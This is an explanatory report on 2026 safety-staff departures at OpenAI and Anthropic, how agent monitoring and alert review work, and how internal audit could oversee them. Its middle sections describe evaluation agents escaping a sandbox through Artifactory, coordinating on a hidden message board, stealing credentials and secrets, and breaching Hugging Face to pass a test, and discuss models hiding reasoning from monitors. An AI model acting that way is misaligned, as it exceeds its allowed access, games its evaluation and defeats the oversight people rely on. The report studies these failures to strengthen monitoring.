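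The articles all depend on the same newspaper report, so their number adds little weight to the original claim. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The denial contradicts only part of the story. Both accounts describe senior specialists who each cover one subject, and The Next Web treats that arrangement as undisputed. It also found no sign that anybody had lost a job.

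People disagree about whether three specialists with the same boss are still a team. OpenAI didn't say in its statement whether they share staff and write one joint assessment of each model or each send Jain a separate one, which would help answer that. It also didn't name the three leads, though Scandinaro may be the self-improvement lead, given his current work.

Jain's position is also slightly unclear. In July OpenAI appointed her interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent one. The August statement omitted the word "interim" but didn't say that the search had ended.

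### Safety staff who left in 2026

Jain was filling in for Johannes Heidecke, one of at least six people with senior safety or ethics posts who left OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026.

| Person and last post | Duty | Left | Known successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic | Research on safeguards | February | None named |
| Joshua Achiam, chief futurist at OpenAI | Had led Mission Alignment until February | July | None named |
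| Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems at OpenAI | Alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and preparedness evaluations | July | Saachi Jain (interim) |
| Sandhini Agarwal, OpenAI | Had led safety teams, and in 2025 chaired the internal advisory group | July | None named |
| Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics at OpenAI | Ethics | August | None named |
| David Robinson, safety transparency lead at OpenAI | Safety reports for major launches | Autumn | None named |

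"None named" means that journalists covering the exit did not name a successor. The companies seldom announce appointments at this level, so they may have filled every one of these posts.

The clearest handover followed Heidecke's departure from OpenAI. Stan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke joined the company in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. Jain, who took over from him, had already led safety teams at OpenAI, so she knew at least part of the work. At the same time, the safety teams began reporting to Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

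Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported Agarwal's departure, which may have left less of a gap than her record suggests. In April 2025, when she had chaired the advisory group for two months, OpenAI said the position would rotate each year. If the company kept to that schedule, someone else was already chairing the group when she left.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* says Bakalar was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist and stayed less than a year. If she had no teammates, her duties would be harder to take over, because her successor would have no one from her team to ask how she reached a decision.

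At Anthropic, Sharma's resignation got a lot of attention because he wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril". Neither Scripps News nor Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports who replaced him. Most of the evidence on handovers concerns OpenAI, but this doesn't mean other companies manage them better.

### Robinson's case against learning from failures

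Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes him as the leader of Safety Systems, but Heidecke held that post. The job title in the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Robinson's successor will have the 12 published reports, but may not learn what he and his colleagues decided to leave out of them, or why.

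Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds some. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". A company can live with such failures as long as it can recover from each one. Robinson thinks this will soon no longer be possible, because models are becoming more capable while researchers still can't guarantee that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well afterwards. He argues that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown.

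Mint reports that he wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also says that before building significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. His examples of good practice are nuclear power plants and busy airports, where layers of safeguards stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

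OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. A few days before the essay appeared, the company had published training guidelines in which it called safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it acknowledged that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

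Both sides therefore accept that AI companies fall short of nuclear or aviation standards. They disagree about whether a company can recognise danger early enough to pause. OpenAI assumes in its answer that it can, whereas Robinson expects some dangers to become visible only after something has failed. Nuclear power and aviation learned many of their own lessons from disasters, so the comparison with them doesn't settle this in his favour. The comparison does support his call for redundancy, which would also protect a company against the loss of any one employee.

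### Reasons for leaving, and the missing measurements

Robinson and Leike both said they left over safety, but other people had different reasons. Brundage mainly wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Candela, who stayed at OpenAI, said management had taken him away from hands-on work. Sharma gave no specific reason, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI at about the same time, objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

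In *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, The Decoder quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explaining the departures to the New Yorker by saying that his "vibes" don't fit with much of traditional AI safety. A source told Axios that the wider executive exits in 2026, many of them from commercial posts, were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Tom's Guide seems right to warn against assuming that everyone who worked on safety left because of a shared disagreement.

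Nobody has published a measurement of OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring before and after these departures. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was weak before the summer's changes. For *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) saw emails in which two employees told top executives that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. The employees sent the emails months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

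That attack came before the reported closure of Preparedness, so the closure can't explain it. The earlier closures might have contributed by removing people executives would have listened to, but this is speculation.

A useful measurement would compare the share of severe alerts that staff answered on time, or the share of staged attacks that monitors caught, in the months before and after a team closed. The result would still be hard to interpret, as with the Liberty shipyards. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026 and its models became more capable over the same months, so the number of alerts could have risen even if nobody had left.

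### Specialists in product teams or a separate safety team

OpenAI has been moving its safety specialists closer to the people who build its models. In the July memo that WIRED saw, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models much faster and release cycles had become much shorter. If a separate team tests a model only when it is finished, a shorter cycle leaves less time to test and change it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, though a spokesperson told Obsolete that this wasn't a very fair description.

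A specialist inside the engineering team can act earlier than a separate team. Suppose engineers write a training exercise that rewards an agent for reaching a certain file by any route, including with a stolen password. A cyber specialist on their team might notice this the same day and ask them to change the scoring, while a separate team might discover it weeks later, when the finished model steals a password during a test. The specialist would also know what the engineers changed yesterday and which of their shortcuts worry them, things people rarely write down. The Next Web points to another weakness of central teams, which can become a place where a company files warnings without acting on them.

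A safety specialist inside a product team finds it harder to object because her manager and colleagues want the model finished. Schuett described this incentive problem in operating teams. At OpenAI, Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety. If research and safety staff disagree about a release, she can settle the matter without anyone above her hearing about it. A separate safety team with direct access to the chief executive or the board could raise the disagreement with them.

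A separate team can also see how risks combine. The cyber lead might find that a model is fairly good at attacking networks, and the self-improvement lead might find that it can improve its own tools, with both results below the threshold for stricter safeguards. Each report would look reassuring, but somebody who read both might worry that the model could turn itself into a much better attacker. In the structure OpenAI describes, the obvious person to notice this is Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety organisation.

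Still, OpenAI's history doesn't suggest that a separate team is enough. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it, even though OpenAI had had several dedicated safety teams for much of the period before that. Another former employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If so, the team's authority depended heavily on who led it and could disappear if that person was reassigned. The two employees who warned about monitoring in 2026 didn't get their way, even though Preparedness probably had its own head at the time.

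The slowdown of Astra in August 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the newer structure. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It extended its strictest monitoring to all Astra use involving tools and kept many Astra workloads paused. Help Net Security reported that meeting the higher security standards caused significant costs and delays to research. According to the Financial Times, Preparedness was no longer a separate team by then. OpenAI hasn't said who decided on the slowdown, but dividing the work by subject evidently didn't prevent it.

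That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and an unusually easy one. The decision came about a week after the reported reorganisation, so staff had probably begun much of the testing behind it under the old arrangement. It also came a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when politicians and regulators were watching the company closely. A specialist with only her own doubts to go on would find it much harder to stop a launch when the company was under less scrutiny.

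A company could keep specialists beside the engineers and also give a small separate group the written power to stop a model, with a named person signing each decision. This would cost more, and the group would still depend on the product teams for much of its information, but it seems better than either arrangement alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adopts part of this approach. A model now needs a safety review before it advances from research to use by employees, and another before public release. But the company says only that its internal advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, so it is unclear when the group must be involved.

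OpenAI shares responsibility for severe alerts among its safety, security and research teams. They receive alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the responsibility is shared, it should remain in place if the company reorganises one of the teams, though OpenAI would still need a rota showing who is on duty.

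## How daily monitoring works and where it depends on particular people

A rota shows who must answer a severe alert at night, but that person can help only if the alert reaches her and she understands it. Software carries out most of the steps between an agent's action and a decision to stop it. People choose the software's settings, though, and a company can lose those people without the system reporting an error.

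### The monitoring chain

The table follows a session from its first record to the repair of a monitor that missed something.

| Step | What runs without people | What needs judgement | What can fail quietly when the owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software records commands, tool use and reasoning text | Which systems to record, and for how long | A new product goes live and nobody connects it to the log |
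| Classification | Classifiers and language models score each session | What counts as harmful, and where to set the threshold | The threshold stays the same while the agents change |
| Ranking | Software sorts alerts by severity | How serious each kind of behaviour is | A new kind of alert lands in the lowest category |
| Human review | Software displays the session and a summary | Whether the alert is real | Newcomers close real alerts as false |
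| Escalation | A paging system calls whoever is on its list | Whether other teams or executives need to know | Alerts go to a closed account or a team that no longer exists |
| Response | A tool pauses or ends the session | Whether to stop one agent or a whole experiment | The remaining staff don't think they have the authority to stop it |
| Repair | Tests replay old incidents | Why the monitor missed a case, and what to change | Missed cases never become tests |

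Every later step depends on the log, because a monitor can't score an unrecorded session. An agent's work may pass through a cloud server, another company's tool and an internal file store, each with its own records. Rao and colleagues list logging across such distributed infrastructure as one of the challenges of monitoring. Somebody has to know which entries belong to the same session and which services keep no useful records.

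New products can also go unmonitored when an employee leaves. Suppose one engineer hears about launches over lunch and connects each product to the log herself. After she leaves, nobody connects the next product. The monitoring dashboard still looks normal because it counts only the sessions it receives.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes how classification works in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Classifiers scan a model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the investigators work in several stages. This design makes sense if the classifiers need little enough compute to run on everything, since the slower investigators then need to read only what the classifiers flag. For its public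 models, OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests, surrounds it with safety classifiers, and also looks for misuse offline.

These classifiers run day and night, but a person had to decide what they should look for. OpenAI's monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards, among other things. Cheating is hard to define because, as OpenAI notes in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, finding a hidden shortcut is sometimes what people want from an intelligent agent.

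Software then sorts the alerts using severity categories that somebody wrote for earlier agents. If a new kind of behaviour fits none of the categories, the alert may end up at the bottom of the queue. This matters more when there are many alerts and few people to read them.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, and 20 of them need somebody to act. Its monitor catches 90% of those 20 and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they show why a small error rate can keep a large team busy:

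- Real alerts: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- All alerts: about 1,018, of which fewer than 2% are real
- Review time at ten minutes each: 1,018 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 170 hours

Reading every session at the same speed without the monitor would take nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour days. The monitor cuts the queue enough for 24 reviewers, who have 192 hours between them, to finish it. If they recognise 95% of the real alerts they read, they find about 17 of the 20 dangerous sessions. The monitor misses two, and the reviewers wrongly dismiss about one.

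Now suppose the company has only 12 reviewers, all of them new, who recognise 70% of real alerts. Between them they have 96 hours, enough for 576 alerts, or 57% of the queue. If they take alerts in no particular order, they read about 10 of the 18 real ones and recognise 7.

| Reviewers | Real alerts recognised | Alerts read per day | Real alerts among them | Dangerous sessions found, out of 20 |
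|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 experienced | 95% | 1,018 | 18 | 17.1 |
| 24 new | 70% | 1,018 | 18 | 12.6 |
| 12 experienced | 95% | 576 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 12 new | 70% | 576 | 10.2 | 7.1 |

In this example, halving the staff does more harm than replacing experts with beginners, but is easier to make up for. If the ranking placed all 18 real alerts among the first 576, 12 experienced reviewers would still find 17 dangerous sessions. Twelve new reviewers would find fewer than 13, because better ranking doesn't help them recognise a dangerous session when they read it.

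Halving the false-alarm rate would also help by shrinking the queue to about 518 alerts, which 12 people could read in 86 hours. But this takes someone who understands why the false alarms occur, because a careless change to the monitor could remove real alerts too.

The example probably overstates how many dangerous sessions the newcomers would find, since it assumes they work as fast as the experts. If they need fifteen minutes for each alert, 12 of them would find fewer than five dangerous sessions a day.

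To tell whether a fall from 17 to 7 reflects safer agents or weaker review, the company could slip old sessions it knows are dangerous into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. It would need to replace these test cases from time to time, because reviewers would soon remember them.

### How long the Hugging Face attack went unnoticed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to contain the agents. They escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and looked outside the sandbox for ways to pass the test.

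METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI's technical report gives the following times, all in UTC:

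| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
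| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to the agents, the first confirmed breach |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
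| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

The breach therefore began eight days and seven hours before the alert that led OpenAI to it. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and did not point to Hugging Face. Staff made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own incident.

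Press accounts suggest longer periods because they start from earlier events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to signals OpenAI missed beforehand. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* goes back to May, when the behaviour behind the attack first emerged, more than two months before the breach. Both are compatible with OpenAI's timeline. Wijk and colleagues also date the start of the attack to 11 July, but their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the detection and response times come only from the company.

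### Why earlier alerts did not stop the agents

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors reading models' chains of thought in many of its main reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. The agents in those evaluations also lacked safeguards that customers' versions of the models had, such as a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on some of the agents' sessions, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

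But the 27 June incident happened despite monitoring. A tool raised an alert, and responders correctly worked out that agents in an evaluation were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The people on call still let the run continue. They seem to have understood what the agents were doing but not how dangerous it was. To see the danger, they needed to judge what such agents might do next, and a description of the activity wouldn't have been enough for that.

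The leaders responsible for the July response also didn't know about the message board or its significance, although a team had seen it in late May and responders had identified it in June. When the leaders rebuilt Artifactory, they closed the routes they knew about and let testing resume. The agents had regained internet access by 8 July.

One reason may be that the signs looked like different kinds of problem. Rao and colleagues separate operational monitoring, which checks whether the service keeps running, from security monitoring. The agents' activity became impossible to ignore in early July because it had brought a service down, and that outage might have looked at first like an ordinary fault. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist.

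The response on 19 July was also slower than the agents' actions. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, agents stole more credentials and used them to read 956 secrets (stored passwords and keys), including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

If OpenAI's later 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm had applied that day, and someone had answered the alert immediately, the pause would have come at about 12:35, two hours before the theft. But the responders would have needed to know what to pause, and they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations by type, which might have helped.

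OpenAI blames the delay on weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings, and doesn't attribute it to staff departures. It says with hindsight that some of the signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although in its technical report it says only that they could have. A similar failure might happen at another company if the only person linking two teams left. At OpenAI, the team that noticed the message board in May may have lost no one and still not have known whom to tell.

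### The Medicare portal

In another case, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The developer learned of this in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The developer took at least six weeks to find out and at least ten more days to tell Australia. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay. The second depended on people deciding whom to inform and when, which incident-reporting laws increasingly cover. In the Hugging Face case, by comparison, OpenAI informed the victim on the day it made the connection.

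### What OpenAI now monitors

OpenAI monitors all Astra use that involves tools. It responded to the July attack by extending chain-of-thought monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The Next Web reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing is monitored.

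This would have brought the ExploitGym runs under the monitors, but someone still has to know that a new model exists and decide whether it is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of internal models behind the attack. Six days later, the company found another version from the same family still running. It had little traffic, and a company may overlook such a version once the researcher who created it has moved on.

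OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment itself, after using what it learned from the attack to improve how it detects this type of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one incident should do well on that incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

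An extra day would have helped only if somebody had used it to stop the agents. The security tool had given OpenAI two weeks' warning on 27 June, but the run continued. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the wider coverage, because a responder who is unsure must now pause the work. Previously, she could let it continue unless she was convinced of the danger.

OpenAI also wants to depend less on the person who receives the page. It is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers within a short time, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. The evaluation would then stop even if the engineer on call slept through the alarm. Somebody would still have to choose what triggers a shutdown. If harmless alerts kept stopping important experiments, researchers would press for a higher threshold, and the company would need someone with enough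 experience and authority to refuse.

Review after the event also relies on software. Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days on OpenAI's premises. They say they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". Companies have more staff and more time than three investigators, but they have far more sessions to read.

### Models whose reasoning is harder to read

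Much of this monitoring assumes that a model's written reasoning gives a fair picture of what it is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent that opens a password file could be fixing a login problem or preparing to steal an account, and its reasoning may show which.

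Less than a year later, OpenAI found that this was becoming harder. Its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. At most output lengths, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote that the method is becoming less effective.

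This may be less worrying than it seems because, according to OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection. A model that can do so when told to may not do so otherwise. OpenAI also thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and in its other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, it is concerning that OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring in August and reported in September that its newest model was harder to monitor this way.

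Some outside experts worry more about later models. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the model's reasoning can happen without appearing as text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. A shared standard seems sensible, since a company that gave up a more efficient design on its own would be at a disadvantage.

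If agents' reasoning becomes less informative, reviewers will have to judge more cases from actions alone. They will then rely more on experience of how agents normally behave in the company's own systems, which newcomers don't have. The departure of experienced reviewers would therefore weaken monitoring more than it does now.

It could also be hard to notice. Suppose that in the invented company a new model's reasoning is less clear, and the monitor catches 70% of the 20 dangerous sessions each day instead of 90%. Real alerts fall from 18 to 14, but with 1,000 false alarms the queue shrinks only from 1,018 to 1,014, which reviewers would be unlikely to notice. The monitor now misses six dangerous sessions a day instead of two. A better-behaved model could make up for this, but only if it cut the number of dangerous sessions from 20 a day to fewer than seven.

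Somebody would have to stage dangerous sessions with the new model and count how many produce an alert to discover the drop. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and these could do part of this job. Somebody would still have to update the staged sessions for each new model, or the monitor may keep passing tests designed for the old model.

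## Internal audit and board oversight

Someone independent should check that the staged sessions are up to date, because the team that runs a monitor has reasons to judge it favorably. In most large companies this would be a job for internal audit. Jonas Schuett, who had earlier applied the three lines model to AI, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that the leading AI companies should have such a unit, and found no public evidence that any of them did. The fullest account of how it might work is *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, which Francesca Gomez and four colleagues published in December 2025.

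### The chief audit executive and the audit plan

The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board or its audit committee. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are and what the company is doing about them, while the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that account. For example, if the risk officer reports that a monitor catches 90% of staged attacks, the audit executive might add that the attacks were designed for a model the company no longer uses.

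Without an internal audit function, part-time directors depend on what executives choose to tell them. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 after members reportedly came to believe he had withheld information. He doesn't claim an internal audit function would have changed the outcome. He also suggests that auditors could receive complaints from staff. An engineer whose research lead threatens to fire her for raising a concern could take that concern to the auditors, who could report it to the board without asking the lead. Internal auditors don't usually handle such complaints, but this would keep sensitive information inside the company.

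Auditors can't check everything, so they start with a plan. In the method Gomez and colleagues propose, auditors first learn what the company is trying to do and list its main risks, scored by likelihood and impact. They then trace how each risk could lead to harm and note the controls along the way, such as monitoring, incident response and the decision to release a model. Each control is a candidate for an audit, and those guarding against the largest remaining risks come first. The board approves the plan, which typically covers 12 months. A sample plan allots 100 days to tests of cyber capabilities, 100 to safety classifiers and 80 to incident response.

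Gomez and colleagues think an AI company should revisit its internal audit plan during the year, perhaps every quarter. This requires little beyond the chief audit executive's time. If half a monitoring team resigns in March, the company can move an audit of monitoring from November to April.

### Scope, sourcing, frequency and access

The first choice in designing the function is what to audit. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels and estimate how quickly findings at each go out of date:

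| Level | A question an auditor might ask | How fast the answer dates | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do classifiers block harmful answers when someone attacks them? | Fast | Models and methods of attack keep changing |
| System | Do logs record what agents do, and do alerts get through? | Moderately | Companies change their infrastructure more slowly |
| Governance | Who can stop a release, and does the board hear objections? | Slowly | Companies seldom change who has authority |

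These ratings are judgements, and the last one looks doubtful for companies that keep losing safety staff. At OpenAI, a finding that "the head of Preparedness reviews every result" would have become outdated more than once between 2024 and 2026. Gomez and colleagues partly recognise this when they discuss audit frequency, warning that restructuring can change a company's risks long before the next yearly audit.

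Auditing only one level can also mislead. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies but had left known software flaws unpatched. An auditor who looked only at governance might have been satisfied.

At the model level, Schuett proposes that auditors examine how the company decides which dangers to test for. Auditors could also try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to see how much the tests reveal about a model's behaviour elsewhere. He wants them to attend staff discussions of the results, because people who are eager to release a model may play down worrying results.

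The second choice is who does the audits. An in-house team knows the company and can keep secrets within the company's existing security, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues prefer to keep the chief audit executive in-house and bring in specialists for particular audits. Companies can change the arrangement as they grow. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had a largely in-house one by 2024.

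A team that combines an outside specialist with an in-house auditor seems particularly suitable after many safety staff leave. The specialist can supply technical knowledge that the company has just lost, and the auditor knows what managers promised to fix last year.

Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. More frequent audits give more current results, but they take time from the people being audited, and a monitoring team that has lost half its staff would find it especially hard to spare a week to answer questions. One alternative is a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives more limited assurance. Gomez and colleagues would use it after incidents or sudden organisational change. Another is continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time. This saves staff from repeated requests for documents, but somebody has to check the auditing software.

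Finally, the company has to decide what auditors may see. For the alert queue, an organisation chart shows who is responsible and a written procedure shows what they should do. Interviews and incident records show what they actually do, and an auditor can check their account against system logs. Without the interviews, records and logs, she can conclude only that the control is well designed.

The most revealing material is also the most dangerous to share. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without any of the company's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors examine such material in a "clean room", a closed computing environment that records what they do and prevents them from copying anything out. If even this is too risky, auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

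### A worked audit of internal agents

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether every AI agent working inside a company has a monitor, a named owner and a deputy. The figures in this example are invented.

She begins with the standard she will apply, a company rule that each agent deployment must have a working monitor, and an owner and a deputy who can each stop the agent. If the company had no such rule, that would be her first finding. She includes agents in test environments because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover.

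She asks for the register of deployments, the staff directory, the on-call rota, the monitors' settings and the past 90 days of alerts. The register would miss any agent that people forgot to register, so she also gets computing bills from finance and a list of the agents' login credentials from security. At OpenAI she might also be able to compare these with a list from Control Room, which the company announced on its *Safety* news page in November 2026 as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

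The register lists 120 deployments. The bills and credentials reveal 126.

Software can compare all 120 registered owners with the staff directory in minutes, so she checks every one. Testing monitors and people takes longer, so she tests only 36 deployments: the six unregistered ones, the ten with the widest permissions, and 20 drawn at random from the other 110 registered ones. She includes all ten with the widest permissions because a random sample can easily miss rare faults. If 11 of the 110 had a broken monitor, a sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in ten. If only two did, it would miss both about two times in three.

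For each of the 36 agents, she stages a harmless violation by having the agent try to edit a dummy permissions file, then waits for an alert. For the 30 registered agents, she also pages the owner and the deputy without warning and asks each of them to pause a test copy of the agent.

| Test | Deployments tested | Passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is in the register | 126 | 120 | Nobody registered six agents |
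| A staged violation raises an alert | 36 | 33 | Three of the unregistered agents have no monitor |
| The owner still works at the company | 120 | 117 | Three owners have left |
| The owner can pause the agent | 30 | 29 | One of the three who left was responsible for this agent |
| The deputy can pause the agent | 30 | 26 | Four deputies lack the necessary permission |

The worst case is an agent that updates software packages for the whole company. Its owner left nine weeks ago. The monitor has since sent 14 alerts, two of them severe, to her closed account. Her deputy didn't know that anyone had named him as deputy and can't stop the agent. The auditor writes this up under the headings that Gomez and colleagues use in their sample report:

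| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk rating | High |
| Finding | An agent with wide permissions has had no owner for nine weeks, and its deputy can't stop it |
| Impact | Nobody read 14 alerts, two of them severe, and nobody on the rota could have stopped the agent |
| Recommendation | Appoint an owner and a working deputy today, have a specialist read the alerts, and transfer agents before closing a leaver's account |
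| Management response | Agreed. New owner appointed, and leaving procedure to change within 30 days |
| Owner of the action | Head of infrastructure |

Appointing a new owner would deal with only one agent. Two other owners have also left, and more will, so the auditor looks for the cause. She finds that the company's checklist for departing staff covers laptops and passwords but omits agents.

At the follow-up, the auditor needs more than an email from the head of infrastructure to close the finding. The auditor lists everyone who has left since the checklist changed, looks up the agents they owned, and pages the new owners. If the head of infrastructure has left too, the corrective action still needs an owner, so the chief audit executive keeps a list of open findings and reports overdue ones to the board.

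The company could also have software compare the register with the staff directory every night, which would catch the next missing owner within a day. The infrastructure team should run that comparison, because the auditors would have trouble judging a control they operated themselves.

The audit can't establish whether the two severe alerts were real, which is why the auditor asked for a specialist to read them.

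### What survives departures, and what doesn't

The auditor could have found the missing owner even if the whole safety team had resigned. Her authority comes from a board-approved charter, so it doesn't lapse when the company reorganises another team. She has a right to see the records, so she needn't persuade a new manager to share them. Her working papers should record the evidence and reasoning behind each conclusion in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the test next year. They may also include things the safety team never wrote down, such as an engineer's reason for setting an alert threshold at 60.

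Gomez and colleagues count this continuity among the main advantages of an in-house team. But an audit unit can also lose people, and replacements would be hard to find. Schuett observes that few people know both AI and internal auditing, and suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

Interviews can also become less reliable after many departures. An auditor needs them to learn how staff work in practice, but the people who remain may not know. A newcomer asked whether the team reviews every severe alert may honestly say yes because he has read that the procedure requires it. The auditor can check his answer by pulling old alerts from the log and seeing what happened to each. She will find it much harder to discover an unwritten task that staff no longer do.

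Executives may also put pressure on auditors. Schuett cites research showing that senior managers often find informal ways to influence a unit that is independent on paper. They have a motive, because an audit can be expensive and delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months more. In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned about weak monitoring. An internal auditor who shared their concerns could have raised them with directors, though this would have taken courage, and the directors would have had to be willing to listen.

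### The objection that internal audit is a show

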